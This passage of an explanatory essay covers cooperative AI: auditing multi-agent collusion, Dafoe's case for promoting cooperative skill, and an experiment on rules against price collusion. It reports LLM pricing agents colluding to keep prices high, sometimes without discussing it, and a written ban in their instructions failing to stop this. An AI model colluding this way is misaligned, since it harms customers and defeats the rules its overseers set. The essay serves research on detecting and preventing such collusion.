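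Auditors need a way to tell collusion from ordinary teamwork. *Colosseum* (2026) proposes giving a group of agents an explicit shared objective, so that an auditor can measure how far the result falls short of the best possible one. The tasks avoid long sequences of decisions, so it is easier to tell whether a subgroup caused the shortfall. The auditor also compares the agents' messages with their actions, because agents may discuss a private plan and never carry it out. The pricing experiments show that agents can also collude without discussing it.

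This approach works best when the auditor knows what the agents should be trying to achieve, so it is harder to apply when agents belong to different companies with different aims. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on such mixed groups, including ways to monitor them and limit the harm they do together (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*).

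### Whether to promote the skill anyway

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm, and they give three reasons.

Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and harm to outsiders is only a side effect. Dafoe compares it to trade, where a new partner may displace an old one but nearly everyone eventually benefits from people being able to trade. The comparison is plausible when everyone can find partners, but two bakers can organise far more easily than two thousand customers. A general increase in skill at cooperating could therefore help small groups exploit large ones.

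They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder, while gains in cooperative skill add up. For threats that could cause destruction, they rely on deterrence and cite the restraint of nuclear powers. As the two traders show, deterrence depends on each side learning of the other's commitments in time. The nuclear record is encouraging, but it is only one case, and it includes the Cuban Missile Crisis.

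Their third reason is that, historically, large cooperative structures, from many-celled organisms to modern states, seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones. This reason has the most evidence, but the evidence is about which structures spread, and those may not be the ones that make their members better off. Dafoe himself says in the interview that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time after the invention of farming.

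Dafoe thinks the hypothesis is probably true and wants researchers to test it before investing too heavily. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have argued strongly for the opposite approach. They think a machine that is brilliant at materials science but socially naive would be safer, because people could manage it without being outwitted. Dafoe replies that rapid technical progress will cause disruption that people can handle only if they cooperate better. Both views are judgements about machines that don't exist yet.

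Developers could concentrate on skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest communication that the receiver is free to ignore, reputation systems, and hardware that can prove what it has observed. They also ask whether commitments that need everyone's consent are safer than commitments one party can make alone. Requiring consent would be safer in the traders' case, because both traders would agree to the swap but the second would never agree to the threat. The two bakers, however, would both agree to keep prices high, so requiring consent protects the parties from each other without protecting outsiders. The argument for favouring cooperative skills is sound, but nobody has yet shown by experiment that developers can train them without the coercive ones.

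**Protecting third parties.** More direct evidence supports rules that protect outsiders. *Institutional AI* (2026) used the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* to compare three conditions: no rule, a ban written into the agents' instructions, and public rules that software enforced while the market ran. The enforced rules reduced collusion compared with both other conditions. Lee reports that each condition had 90 runs and that the written ban alone did not reduce collusion.

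The result suggests that a company can't meet its duty to customers by telling its pricing agent to obey the law. But enforcement is easy in a simulation, where the software can record every seller's choices. A real authority would have to get that information from the companies, then decide how high prices can go before it steps in, even if nobody agreed to raise them.
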